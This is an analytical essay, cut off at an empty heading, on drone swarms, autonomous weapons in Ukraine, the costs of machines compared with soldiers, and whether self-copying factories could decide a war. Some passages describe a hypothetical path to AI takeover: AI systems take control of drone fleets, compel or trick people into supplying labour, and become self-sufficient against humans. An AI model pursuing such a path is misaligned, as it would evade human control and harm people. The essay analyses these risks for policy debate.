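# Drone swarms and walking artillery: what robotic weapons can do, what they cost beside soldiers, and whether factories would decide a war between machines and people

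## The machines, the terms and the question

Robotic weapons are armed machines that carry no crew. A person may steer one from a distance, pick its target and leave the rest to software, or switch it on and let it find targets by itself. Armies have used guided missiles and remotely piloted aircraft for decades, but most were expensive and used in modest numbers. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on large numbers of small aircraft that one soldier can carry and that cost so little the armies plan on losing them. Military writers call such machines attritable.

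Robotic weapons range from swarms of small drones to large ground machines that carry a heavy gun. The ground machines now move on wheels or tracks and may one day walk. People who write about either kind tend to end up asking whether an army of machines could beat an army of soldiers, and whether it would do so by winning battles or by replacing its losses faster than the other side could.

### The families of machine

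A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft light enough for one person to carry, usually a quadcopter (four rotors, no wings). Some are used only for observation, and some drop grenades. The FPV ("first-person view") drone changed the fighting most. Its pilot flies it through its own camera and usually crashes it into the target, so it works as a guided munition. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), an early study from a Washington think tank, describes FPV drones as very cheap antitank weapons with roughly six times the reach of the most advanced antitank missile. But they carried a small charge, needed a skilled pilot, and more often disabled a large vehicle than destroyed it when they hit.

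One-way attack drones also destroy themselves when they strike, but they are larger and fly much farther. The Iranian-designed Shahed is the standard example. Russia launched about 55,000 such drones in 2025, around five times as many as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026).

Interceptor drones are designed to hit other drones. Early in the war, Ukraine fired air-defence missiles at drones worth far less than the missiles. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes how Ukraine shifted towards gun teams, passive sensors and cheap interceptors because firing missiles at drones was ruinously expensive.

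On land, the common robot runs on wheels or tracks and is known in military papers as an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) likens Ukraine's UGVs to trolleys. These robots haul food and ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, and some carry machine guns.

Four-legged robots also carry weapons, though light ones. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* reports that the Chinese army showed a new generation at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 and has since used them in street-fighting exercises. Their weapons include rifles, grenade launchers and very small missiles. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* (2026) shows a Chinese robot dog with four tubes for short-range antitank missiles. The AS2-W, a "robot wolf" on wheels from the Chinese firm Unitree, weighs 25 kg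 and travels about 25 km with a 16 kg load, according to TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'*. A single 155 mm shell, common in Western heavy artillery, weighs more than 40 kg.

Walking artillery would be a large legged machine that carries a gun or a rocket launcher. No army appears to field one. The nearest published hardware is a firefighting robot, a hydraulic six-legged machine of the 10-ton class. *Locomotion Design and Experimental Validation* (2026) reports that it walked steadily and repeatably on flat ground, and describes this as "evidence that legged locomotion at the multi-ton scale is feasible". The test shows that legs can bear the weight on flat ground, where they have the least advantage over wheels. It doesn't show whether they can do so in mud or under the recoil of a gun.

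Walking artillery is only an idea, and armies that want mobile guns are buying wheeled ones. The U.S. Army's *Army selects Mobile Tactical Cannon prototype system to advance Fires modernization* covers up to 18 wheeled self-propelled howitzers for about four years of trials. The U.S. Army is also developing an autonomous launcher. Soldiers fired an earlier version in June 2025, and the Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026) announces the next step.

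### How small drones took over the front in Ukraine

Small drones were first used in the war for reconnaissance. In spring 2022 Ukrainian units flew commercial Mavic quadcopters, made by the Chinese company DJI, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how each side then adapted to the other. Russia used truck-mounted jammers to block the radio link between pilot and drone, and Ukrainian crews responded with signal amplifiers and remote antennas. FPV drones arrived in early 2023, which let the same team both find a target and hit it. Jammers then shrank from truck-mounted systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg. In 2024 drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable came into wide use, and jammers don't affect them because they send no radio signal. By 2025 some drones had terminal guidance, software that steers them over the last stretch to a target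 a person has chosen.

Drones' share of casualties rose from under 10% in 2022 to 70–80% by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. These figures are an experienced officer's estimate, not a count, and come from an interview with one Ukrainian platoon commander. Later official figures are similar. In September 2026 Ukrainian forces killed or irrecoverably wounded 46,230 Russian soldiers, and drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or about 70%, according to General Staff figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

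Those are Ukraine's figures for its enemy's losses. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry says video confirms each drone hit, but units earn points towards new equipment for verified hits, which gives them a reason to record as many as they can. Independent analysts, including Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, give a somewhat higher figure, attributing 80% of all casualties to drones, NPR reported in October 2026. A range of 70 to 80% seems safe enough to use.

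Some sources give larger percentages, but these measure drones' share of strikes. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a claim by Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that drones make 95% of battlefield strikes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) gives about 90%. A strike may hit a truck, an antenna or another drone. By the ministry's count, a little over a million verified strikes in roughly the first half of 2026 killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers, fewer than one for every five strikes.

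In the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the most drone-heavy before 2022, drones caused around 45% of the losses in armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences, according to Ifri's *Design, Destroy, Dominate*. As late as February 2024, CNAS judged that drones mattered more for spotting targets than for striking them, that artillery dominated the battlefield and that drones amounted to an evolution in warfare. That judgement no longer holds for casualties, but CNAS's point about explosive power does, since a small drone still delivers much less of it than a salvo of shells.

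Soldiers' work at the front has also changed. A belt 10 to 20 miles wide, which soldiers call the kill zone, now straddles the line, and in many places Ukraine holds its side with fewer than ten soldiers per mile. They live underground in groups of two to four and mostly act as spotters for drone crews farther back. One Ukrainian officer told NPR that a group had needed four hours to walk a kilometre. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a tank platoon commander says the tank duels he remembers from earlier in the war are almost impossible today. Few soldiers remain in the belt, but neither army has managed without them.

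### Who picks the target

In most of these strikes a person chose the target. How much else the person does varies, which matters a great deal for any claim about armies of machines.

Under remote control, a pilot flies the drone all the way to impact. If jamming or a hillside cuts the link, the attack usually fails. Much of the debate borrows its vocabulary from the US Department of Defense. The department's original rules on autonomy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), excluded munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as these drones.

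With more automation, a person chooses the target and software does the rest. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning it may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles from moving on to unselected targets if they lost contact. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia, roughly fits this category. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could correct the flight path after the signal dropped and rank the targets in view.

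Some machines choose targets themselves. The Pentagon's January 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a human supervisor could still stop. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and attack radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s. Russia's V2U attack drone, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to find and attack a wider set of targets on its own, though that description comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

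Some weapons are hard to classify under these definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the use of drones in Libya as one of the first documented cases of machines making targeting decisions, based on a 2021 United Nations report. But the maker of the drone, the Turkish Kargu-2, disputes that it acted autonomously. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Just Security sensibly concludes that autonomy depends on what an army permits as well as on what the machine can do.

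It also gives a harder case, in which a commander sends drones against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A White House memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to review its own definition.

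### Many drones and a swarm

In the stricter sense, a swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, though news reports often use the word for any large group of drones. Drones that many pilots fly separately are massed drones. If a swarm loses a drone, another takes over its target, which happens among massed drones only if another pilot notices the loss.

The two also need very different numbers of people. Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* published in The Straits Times. At six people each, a thousand drones in use at once would need six thousand people. If a single commander could run a swarm, the number of crew would no longer depend on the number of machines, and much of the case for cheap robotic armies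 relies on this.

Drones can swarm to different degrees. The V2U does so crudely, using coloured wings. Each colour has a place in the queue of targets, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its task. If it loses sight of the one ahead, it may move up before its turn and take its followers with it. A large number of drones is not enough to show that they are swarming. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but *The Economist* said only that swarms may have played a role.

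Kostiuk and colleagues found that crews in Ukraine have mostly used teams of three to eight drones, which they regard as limited teamwork and not yet true swarming. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarms* (2026) summarises a *60 Minutes* report from that March, which similarly found that both countries were close to a coordinated attack swarm but neither had one. The drones that cause most of the casualties in Ukraine are therefore massed rather than swarming, and they take a great many people to operate.

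### Two kinds of war between machines and people

The phrase "a war between machines and people" has two meanings, and switching between them leads to faulty arguments.

In the more familiar meaning, a state fights mostly with machines against an army made up mostly of people. Ukraine is the nearest real case, but only a partial one, since both armies have drones and infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* reports a Ukrainian drone commander's claim that Russian losses had exceeded replacements by at least 8,776 soldiers since the start of winter. He is an interested party, and Russia went on fighting.

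To win such a war, the machines must do enough of a soldier's work to take ground or deny it to the enemy. Each result must also cost less than the enemy has to spend to repair the damage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes this the test of whether an AI system matters strategically: it must let one side destroy forces "at a fraction of the cost" the other must pay to defend or replace them. The factories must also keep up after the enemy has adapted its defences and begun to attack the factories themselves. Throughout the war, the state still has people working as pilots, mechanics and factory workers, and a government that can negotiate or give in.

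In the other meaning, AI systems act against people, including those who built them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Governments hand their defence to drones because it saves money and lives. Human operators command the fleets at first, but AI systems become so good at controlling large groups of drones that almost all control passes to them, and tens of millions of drones can then act together. Leaders then write their "red lines" into the software to look tough, and find them hard to remove, partly because doing so looks weak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds the worry that autonomous weapons would remove the check provided by human soldiers, who can refuse an unethical order. The *Taxonomy* gives no probability for its scenario, and no war so far resembles it.

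The conditions for victory are also stricter here. The AI systems would need to control many weapons and be able to choose targets without a person's consent. In a short war, the machines they had on the first day might be enough. In a long one, they would need electricity, spare parts and chips, which today depend on human labour. They would have to compel that labour, trick people into supplying it, or do without it. An AI that could maintain and expand its machines with no human work would be self-sufficient. A state that sends drones against an army of people does not need to be self-sufficient in this sense.

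The disagreements that matter run through both kinds of war:

- Do cheap machines replace soldiers, or do they move soldiers underground and into control rooms while still depending on them?
- How well can a swarm work when jamming cuts its links and the targets move or hide?
- Would a large ground machine gain anything from legs, on a battlefield where even tanks struggle to get near the front?
- What does a machine cost beside a soldier, once the bill includes every drone that missed and everyone who flew and repaired it?
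- When do numbers beat quality, and how far do nets, guns and interceptors change the answer?
- How fast could factories turn out more machines, given that both Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese motors, magnets, batteries and chips?
- Could machines keep fighting and building if people stopped helping them?

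## Will cheap machines replace soldiers? The two main views

Replacing soldiers can mean taking people out of the most dangerous positions, or it can mean needing fewer people in the army altogether. Ukraine has greatly reduced the number of soldiers on its front line. A drop in the total number an army needs is harder to see, because a soldier who leaves the trench may simply have joined a drone crew. People who expect machines to take over argue mainly that machines cost less than soldiers. Their critics answer that drones are one more weapon, and that using them well takes a lot of people.

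### People get dearer, machines get cheaper

The economist Noah Smith gives the simplest version of the cost argument in *The future of war is the future of society*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Noahpinion that revisits a prediction he made in 2013. Smith argues that infantry came to dominate war because gunmen were cheap. A farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot a mounted archer of 1400, who had trained all his life, off his horse. If a machine that does the same work becomes cheaper still, he reasons, it will replace the infantryman as the gunman replaced the archer.

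Smith expects this because soldiers are getting more expensive, while machines tend to get cheaper and AI keeps improving. A soldier's cost rises with lifetime earnings and the value a society places on each life, and both go up as economies grow. He admits that today's drones don't quite fit the prediction, since skilled pilots are scarce and have to stay fairly near the front, but he expects AI to replace the pilots. His argument doesn't give a firm date, and it implies that the date would vary by country, because a country with low wages could afford infantry for longer than a rich one.

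By May 2026 Smith thought most of this had come true. He writes in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* that the age of the infantryman is "rapidly drawing to a close". The economic historian Brad DeLong republished the piece with comments. Smith's most striking evidence is a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. About ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, faced a battle group of several thousand that had made no attempt to hide its tents and armoured vehicles. In about half a day the Ukrainians mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 strikes on other targets.

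That is a real saving in people, but it came against troops who had not learned to cope with drones. DeLong agrees that an army skilled with drones can wear down one that isn't, but asks what war looks like when both sides have the skill. Russia and Ukraine both do, and they still use infantry. Smith grants that nobody can yet hold territory without people. Some of his figures also look too high. He says Ukraine uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day, or almost 22 million a year, but in the same essay he gives Ukraine's output for the previous year as 4 million.

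### Which part of an army is slowest to replace

In *The End of the Exposed Warfighter* (2026), a preprint without peer review, the independent writer Michael Aaron Cody builds a fuller theory on the same foundation. Despite the title, he argues only that soldiers have become uneconomic in what he calls the exposure layer, the zone where the two sides first find and fire on each other. Even there, the claim depends on cheap machines achieving at least as much as soldiers for a fraction of the cost. People would still command, fly drones from a distance and occupy ground.

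The argument is that both sides in a long war constantly lose people and equipment, so what an army can do next month depends on how fast it replaces them. By Cody's figures, replacing an FPV drone takes about two weeks, and replacing an infantryman takes six months to a year. A factory can speed up by adding shifts or simplifying a design, but a training school that hurries its recruits turns out soldiers who fight worse and die sooner, which Cody thinks happened after Russia called up about 300,000 men in 2022. Whatever takes longest to replace therefore limits what the whole army can do. Cody finds a precedent in 1918, when Britain and France were running short of men while their factories were still producing. Voters add to the pressure to use machines, because they may turn against a government over dead soldiers but not over lost drones.

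Cody answers the usual objections. If jammers and other defences stop nine drones in ten, an army that launches 10,000 in a month still gets 1,000 through. He agrees that drones can't occupy ground, but says they can wear down the defenders before infantry moves in. Ukraine has lost territory while using drones in vast numbers, but he thinks Russia has lost trained men and vehicles in taking it faster than it can replace them. He also argues that each new defence, such as a cage welded onto a tank, makes the tank more expensive without making it safe.

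The comparison between a soldier and a drone is weak because a soldier may serve for years, while an FPV drone usually makes one attack and needs someone to fly it. It is more accurate to compare an infantryman with a drone crew that has a steady supply of drones. Crews take time to train, so if the slowest part sets the pace, training can limit an army of drones too. Cody gives good reason to think that people are more useful as pilots than as riflemen in the open, but an army that follows his advice still has to find and replace people.

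His answer about lost territory is also hard to test without an estimate of how long Russia can keep fighting. He cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia met its recruitment targets for 2025 but could not build reserves large enough to flood a sector of the front.

### Aircraft without pilots, and "precise mass"

The cost argument is clearer for aircraft, because carrying a person makes them heavier and more expensive. Zachary Burdette and six co-authors make this case for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and nobody has to train a pilot to sit in it. An air force could store the aircraft for years and test it occasionally, as it does with missiles.

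ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports a RAND estimate that a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American aircraft, costs 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. In the past, a side that relied on numbers to beat better aircraft had to outspend its enemy. AI could let such a side field the larger force for less money, and the RAND researchers use attrition equations from the First World War to argue that the larger force could win.

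American planners have worked with an even wider cost gap. *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall. He expected one uncrewed combat aircraft of the kind the service is developing to cost $25–30 million, about a tenth of the original estimate for the next crewed fighter. At that price, no air force would use them up as freely as Ukraine uses up quadcopters.

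Such aircraft are also better suited to storage than small drones are. Jammers and radio links in Ukraine have changed so often that a small drone stored for several years would probably need new electronics to be useful there, although Cody writes that drones keep indefinitely.

Much of this thinking draws on what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls precise mass. Armies long had to choose between a few accurate weapons, such as cruise missiles, and large numbers of inaccurate ones. One-way attack drones like the Shahed offer similar accuracy at a price that lets an army launch thousands. The United States has now copied the Shahed. The American version, LUCAS, flew in combat less than a year after its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, according to Jake Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the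 Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

Small drones are both numerous and accurate, but have a shorter range. On one part of the Ukrainian front in February 2026, FPV units had a "targeting efficiency" of around 50 to 60%, against 0.5 to 1.5% for artillery. The Irregular Warfare Center takes these figures from data published by a Ukrainian drone operator. The difference in usefulness is smaller than the difference in targeting efficiency, because gunners fire many shells to keep the enemy under cover and don't expect each one to hit.

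Precise mass explains why armies want so many drones, but it may not reduce the number of soldiers, since a cheap drone may replace an expensive missile rather than infantry. It might even require more people. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the spread of cheap drones partly through Jevons's paradox, the observation that when people can use something more efficiently, they often use more of it in total. An army that saves money on each drone may fly many more of them, and as long as each drone needs a crew, it will need more crews too.

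### Evolution or revolution

In 2024, CNAS judged that drones in Ukraine were an evolution in warfare rather than a revolution, for reasons that applied to the drones of that time. People piloted most of them, few shared a network, and they were so small that each had only a local effect. Neither army could keep an advantage for long, because much of the technology was commercial and the enemy soon copied it. Older, more expensive weapons could do all the drones' main jobs. Drones survived no better than crewed aircraft, but commanders valued them because they could send one on a mission that would probably fail and then buy another.

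Stacie Pettyjohn, who wrote the 2024 study, thought that drones with more autonomy and better links to other weapons might one day bring a true revolution. In February 2026 she and Molly Campbell warned that the United States lacked the defences, doctrine and urgency to counter enemy drones, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026). The warning sounds more urgent than the study, but someone could accept it and still call the change evolutionary.

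The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in April that several trends in Ukraine together meet the criteria for a "revolution in military affairs", the strategists' term for a structural shift in warfare. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon limits the claim to what he calls the close fight, where mass-produced drones have taken over from artillery and almost nothing moves unobserved along a static front of some 600 miles. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* accepts this but warns that a revolution in the close fight does not yet justify redesigning a whole military around drones.

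Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* holds to the older view, partly because neither army has broken through the other's defences. That is a poor test, because drones are one reason neither side can gather troops for an assault. The article also cites RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target in 2024. If the success rate of February 2026 holds beyond one stretch of the front, crews have improved a good deal since then. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) gives a better reason for caution: defences against drones are also developing quickly and may end their dominance.

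The choice of word does little to settle whether machines will replace soldiers. Machine guns and tanks changed how armies fought, but the armies that used them still needed millions of men.

### The people behind the drones

The critics make a stronger case when they point out how many people drones need. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, found that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, even though software that does part of the flying has become easier to get. Soldiers there estimate that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Engineers spend hours making new software work on different makes of drone, and signals officers try to stop hundreds of friendly systems from interfering with one another. The catapults that launch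 larger drones break after roughly twenty uses, and someone has to repair them.

Drone operators and support troops are not safe. Smith's own Noahpinion essay quotes Michael Kofman, an analyst of the war, who reports that Ukrainian casualties have shifted from infantry towards drone operators, logistics troops and other supporting roles. In many brigades, few infantry remain at the front, and infantry now suffer the smaller share of casualties. Each side hunts the other's drone crews, so the danger zone now includes people who were supposed to have left it. Kofman adds that ground robots show considerable promise for reducing casualties but need more skilled and better-trained operators.

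Ukraine's drone commanders seem to hold a similar view. Can Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that they increasingly treat drones as a way to build up a force and destroy the enemy's. In their view, he writes, "unmanned systems do not replace soldiers".

The reply is that better software will make the pilots unnecessary. Smith's 2026 essay relies heavily on Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance systems. Azhnyuk describes a soldier who takes out a smartphone, shows the drone roughly where the enemy is and sends it off. The drone finds the target, bombs it, checks the damage and flies home. If this became routine, an army could skip most of those months of training, though it would still need people to charge, repair and load the drones.

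Even Azhnyuk, who sells this technology, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, Steckler notes. The software in wide use is more modest and still needs a pilot. Steckler cites a CSIS finding from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the strikes were still not very precise.

Steckler also thinks small drones may need human operators for some time because they can carry so little computing and sensing equipment. The best object-recognition software that fits on a small onboard computer performs roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and every extra sensor adds weight and drains the battery. Large aircraft can carry the equipment, so he thinks the US military may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

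This would be a problem for the cost argument, because Smith's prediction depends on machines that can operate without pilots and are cheap enough to lose in large numbers. The cheap machines would still need pilots, and those that could operate without them would be too expensive to lose in such numbers.

### Who would command the machines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the most dramatic change will be in how commanders direct their forces (command and control), rather than in the drones themselves. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects this change to come with the move from massed drones to swarms. Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies largely because no human commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. He compares the problem to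 a football match with a hundred players on each side and fifty balls. People would need a completely new way to organise it, but machines might coordinate it directly.

Scharre expects this to take several decades. People might then be like coaches on the sideline, who can change the general plan but can't step in from moment to moment.

For the near future, Scharre's view counts against Smith's. An army that hands out remotely piloted drones but keeps its old structure has gained little more than a useful weapon. In the long run, though, Scharre allows machines a larger role than Cody does. Cody moves people back from the front into command, which he thinks only humans can do. Scharre thinks people may eventually be too slow to command. This frightens him, because nobody knows how to stop a war that moves faster than humans can follow, and he wants people to keep control.

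Burdette and his colleagues expect less upheaval. According to ScienceBlog, they argue that armies will go on letting senior commanders set goals while local units decide how to reach them, because the main constraint is information, not brainpower. Headquarters and the unit at the front each know things the other doesn't. Faster computers would help both but wouldn't close that gap. Scharre's swarm would have to close it by sharing what each drone sees, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming the links.

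Rules about the use of force also slow armies down. Steckler reports that American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An army that keeps a person responsible for each use of force gives up some of the speed of machines, but it has good legal and moral reasons to do so.

### Why armies change slowly

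The sceptics also draw on Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which how fast an army adopts a new technology depends on how much money it has and how much it must reorganise to use the technology at scale. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in another RAND paper, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*. They argue that the Pentagon must change its doctrine, training, organisation and culture together to get the full benefit of drones.

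Steckler builds on Horowitz's theory to explain why the US military has been slow to adopt autonomous drones. He finds eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting machines into units, and human oversight.

His best example comes from his own branch. During a deployment to Iraq in 2006, Army helicopters that worked with drones raised their mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to the colonel in charge. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its dedication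 to pairing helicopters with drones.

A later programme, Replicator, was meant to deliver several thousand attritable machines within two years. It had delivered hundreds by its deadline of August 2025. Most of these were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

These failures occurred in the US military in peacetime or in limited wars, so they don't show that machines can't do soldiers' work. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal enemy would remove most of the barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. Ukraine has already cut the time needed to test and approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

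But Ukraine is also the hardest case to explain for those who expect machines to replace soldiers soon. It has every reason to spare its soldiers and few of the Pentagon's habits, yet it still hasn't adopted fully autonomous systems at scale. Steckler argues that this is because human pilots still do better than the available autonomous systems.

### What would settle the argument

Several parts of this dispute depend on measurable facts. One is the number of people needed to keep a drone in use, from pilot to mechanic. Smith's argument holds only if that number falls steeply as software improves, while Steckler expects small, cheap drones to keep needing operators for some time. If Ukraine began to fly more drones while training fewer pilots, that would be strong evidence for Smith.

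Cody's theory depends on how long drone crews survive compared with infantry, and on how quickly an army can train replacements. Kofman's account of the casualties suggests that crews are in more danger than Cody assumes, but it includes no loss rates. If an army's drone crews died as fast as its riflemen once did, it would have more firepower but would still be short of people.

The two sides also disagree about how much work is left for soldiers once drones do most of the killing. Cody treats occupation as a separate, later phase. In Ukraine, however, soldiers in dugouts are holding ground at the same time as drones fight overhead. Machines would have to hold ground too before an army could leave the front line empty.

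The two sides also disagree about price. Sceptics want any comparison between a $500 drone and a $5 million tank to include the drones that miss, the crews' wages and the cost of getting past new defences. Smith and Cody think the gap is so wide that drones would still be cheaper with all of this included. They may well be right about tanks, but the margin is much smaller when the target is a single soldier in a dugout.

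## The view that factories would decide a war between machines and people

Cody argued that whatever an army replaces most slowly limits the whole army, and that drones take weeks to replace while infantrymen take months. Some writers on AI go further, arguing that if machines could build factories as well as weapons, their side could keep increasing its output during a war, lose most of the battles, and still finish with the larger force.

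### How a side could lose battles and win the war

An army of people draws its replacements from adults who are already alive, because a child born when a war starts takes about 18 years to reach military age and then needs months of training. Even under very good conditions, the human population grows by only about 4% a year, according to the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024). His guest, the researcher Carl Shulman, adds that each person has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a trained AI can be copied to a new computer.

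Few wars last 18 years, and a large country starts with millions of adults it hasn't called up, so the time it takes a person to grow up matters less than it seems to. The supply of new soldiers depends on how many adults the country can spare from other work and how quickly it can train them. A machine needs only parts and a place on the assembly line, and a country can add assembly lines.

Suppose an army of people destroys five machines for every soldier it loses. It loses 20,000 soldiers a month and trains 15,000. The machines' side loses 100,000 machines a month and at first makes only 60,000, but its output doubles every year. In the tenth month, output overtakes losses. After two years, the army has shrunk by 120,000 soldiers despite its five-to-one advantage, and the factories are making 240,000 machines a month.

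The machines' side needs about 212,000 machines in reserve to survive the first nine months. The example also assumes constant monthly losses, but in a real war losses would change with the size of each force, a relationship that Lanchester's laws are meant to describe. The most demanding assumption is that output doubles every year.

### An industry that copies itself

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They argue that once AI can do human work, robot factories could build more and better robot factories, and growth would speed up in three stages.

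In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough figures: better advice makes each worker twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and office workers who move to manual jobs double the workforce.

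The first two figures come from today's gaps between average and top workers and between average and top firms. The estimate therefore assumes that advice can close those gaps, though some top firms may be ahead because they own better machines. It also assumes there are enough tools and floor space for twice as many manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar give no timetable for the tenfold gain, which they expect to depend partly on regulation and how well people adapt.

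In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including the work of making robots. No single robot would copy itself. A network of factories would make the parts and machines for another such network. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doubling times at about a year, using two calculations:

- American manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Factories that ran day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less.
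- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories, and of building them in a hurry, raises this to between one and two years. Cheap AI design and management could then bring it back to about a year.

Both calculations assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Their appendix ends with a slower estimate of "a few years" for the initial doubling time, so one year is towards the fast end of what they think likely. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience and robots get cheaper, but the only learning curve they found for robots came from an investment firm that didn't publish its raw data.

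In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build almost anything, and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. The analogy shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could build a machine that does it. The argument about war doesn't depend on this stage.

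### A firmer estimate of the doubling time

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, provides better support for the one-year figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots did the work and most of the output went into more capacity.

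Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also estimates that an automated economy would double about once a year, with no new technology beyond the automation itself. Its range is nine months to 1.2 years, after allowing for construction delays and costlier energy and mining. The lower figure requires every plant to run around the clock, every day. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

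Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Investing much more would achieve little, since the extra factories would have no workers. Binder's central claim is that machines remove this limit, because an economy can then manufacture its own workforce.

The argument depends entirely on full automation, which Binder says current AI systems are not close to providing. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is a fair answer for a country whose people and machines are on the same side, but in a war between AI systems and people, the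 workers who could do the remaining task would be on the side fighting the machines.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, writes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and the tables can't show whether or when it will come.

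### What losses do to growth

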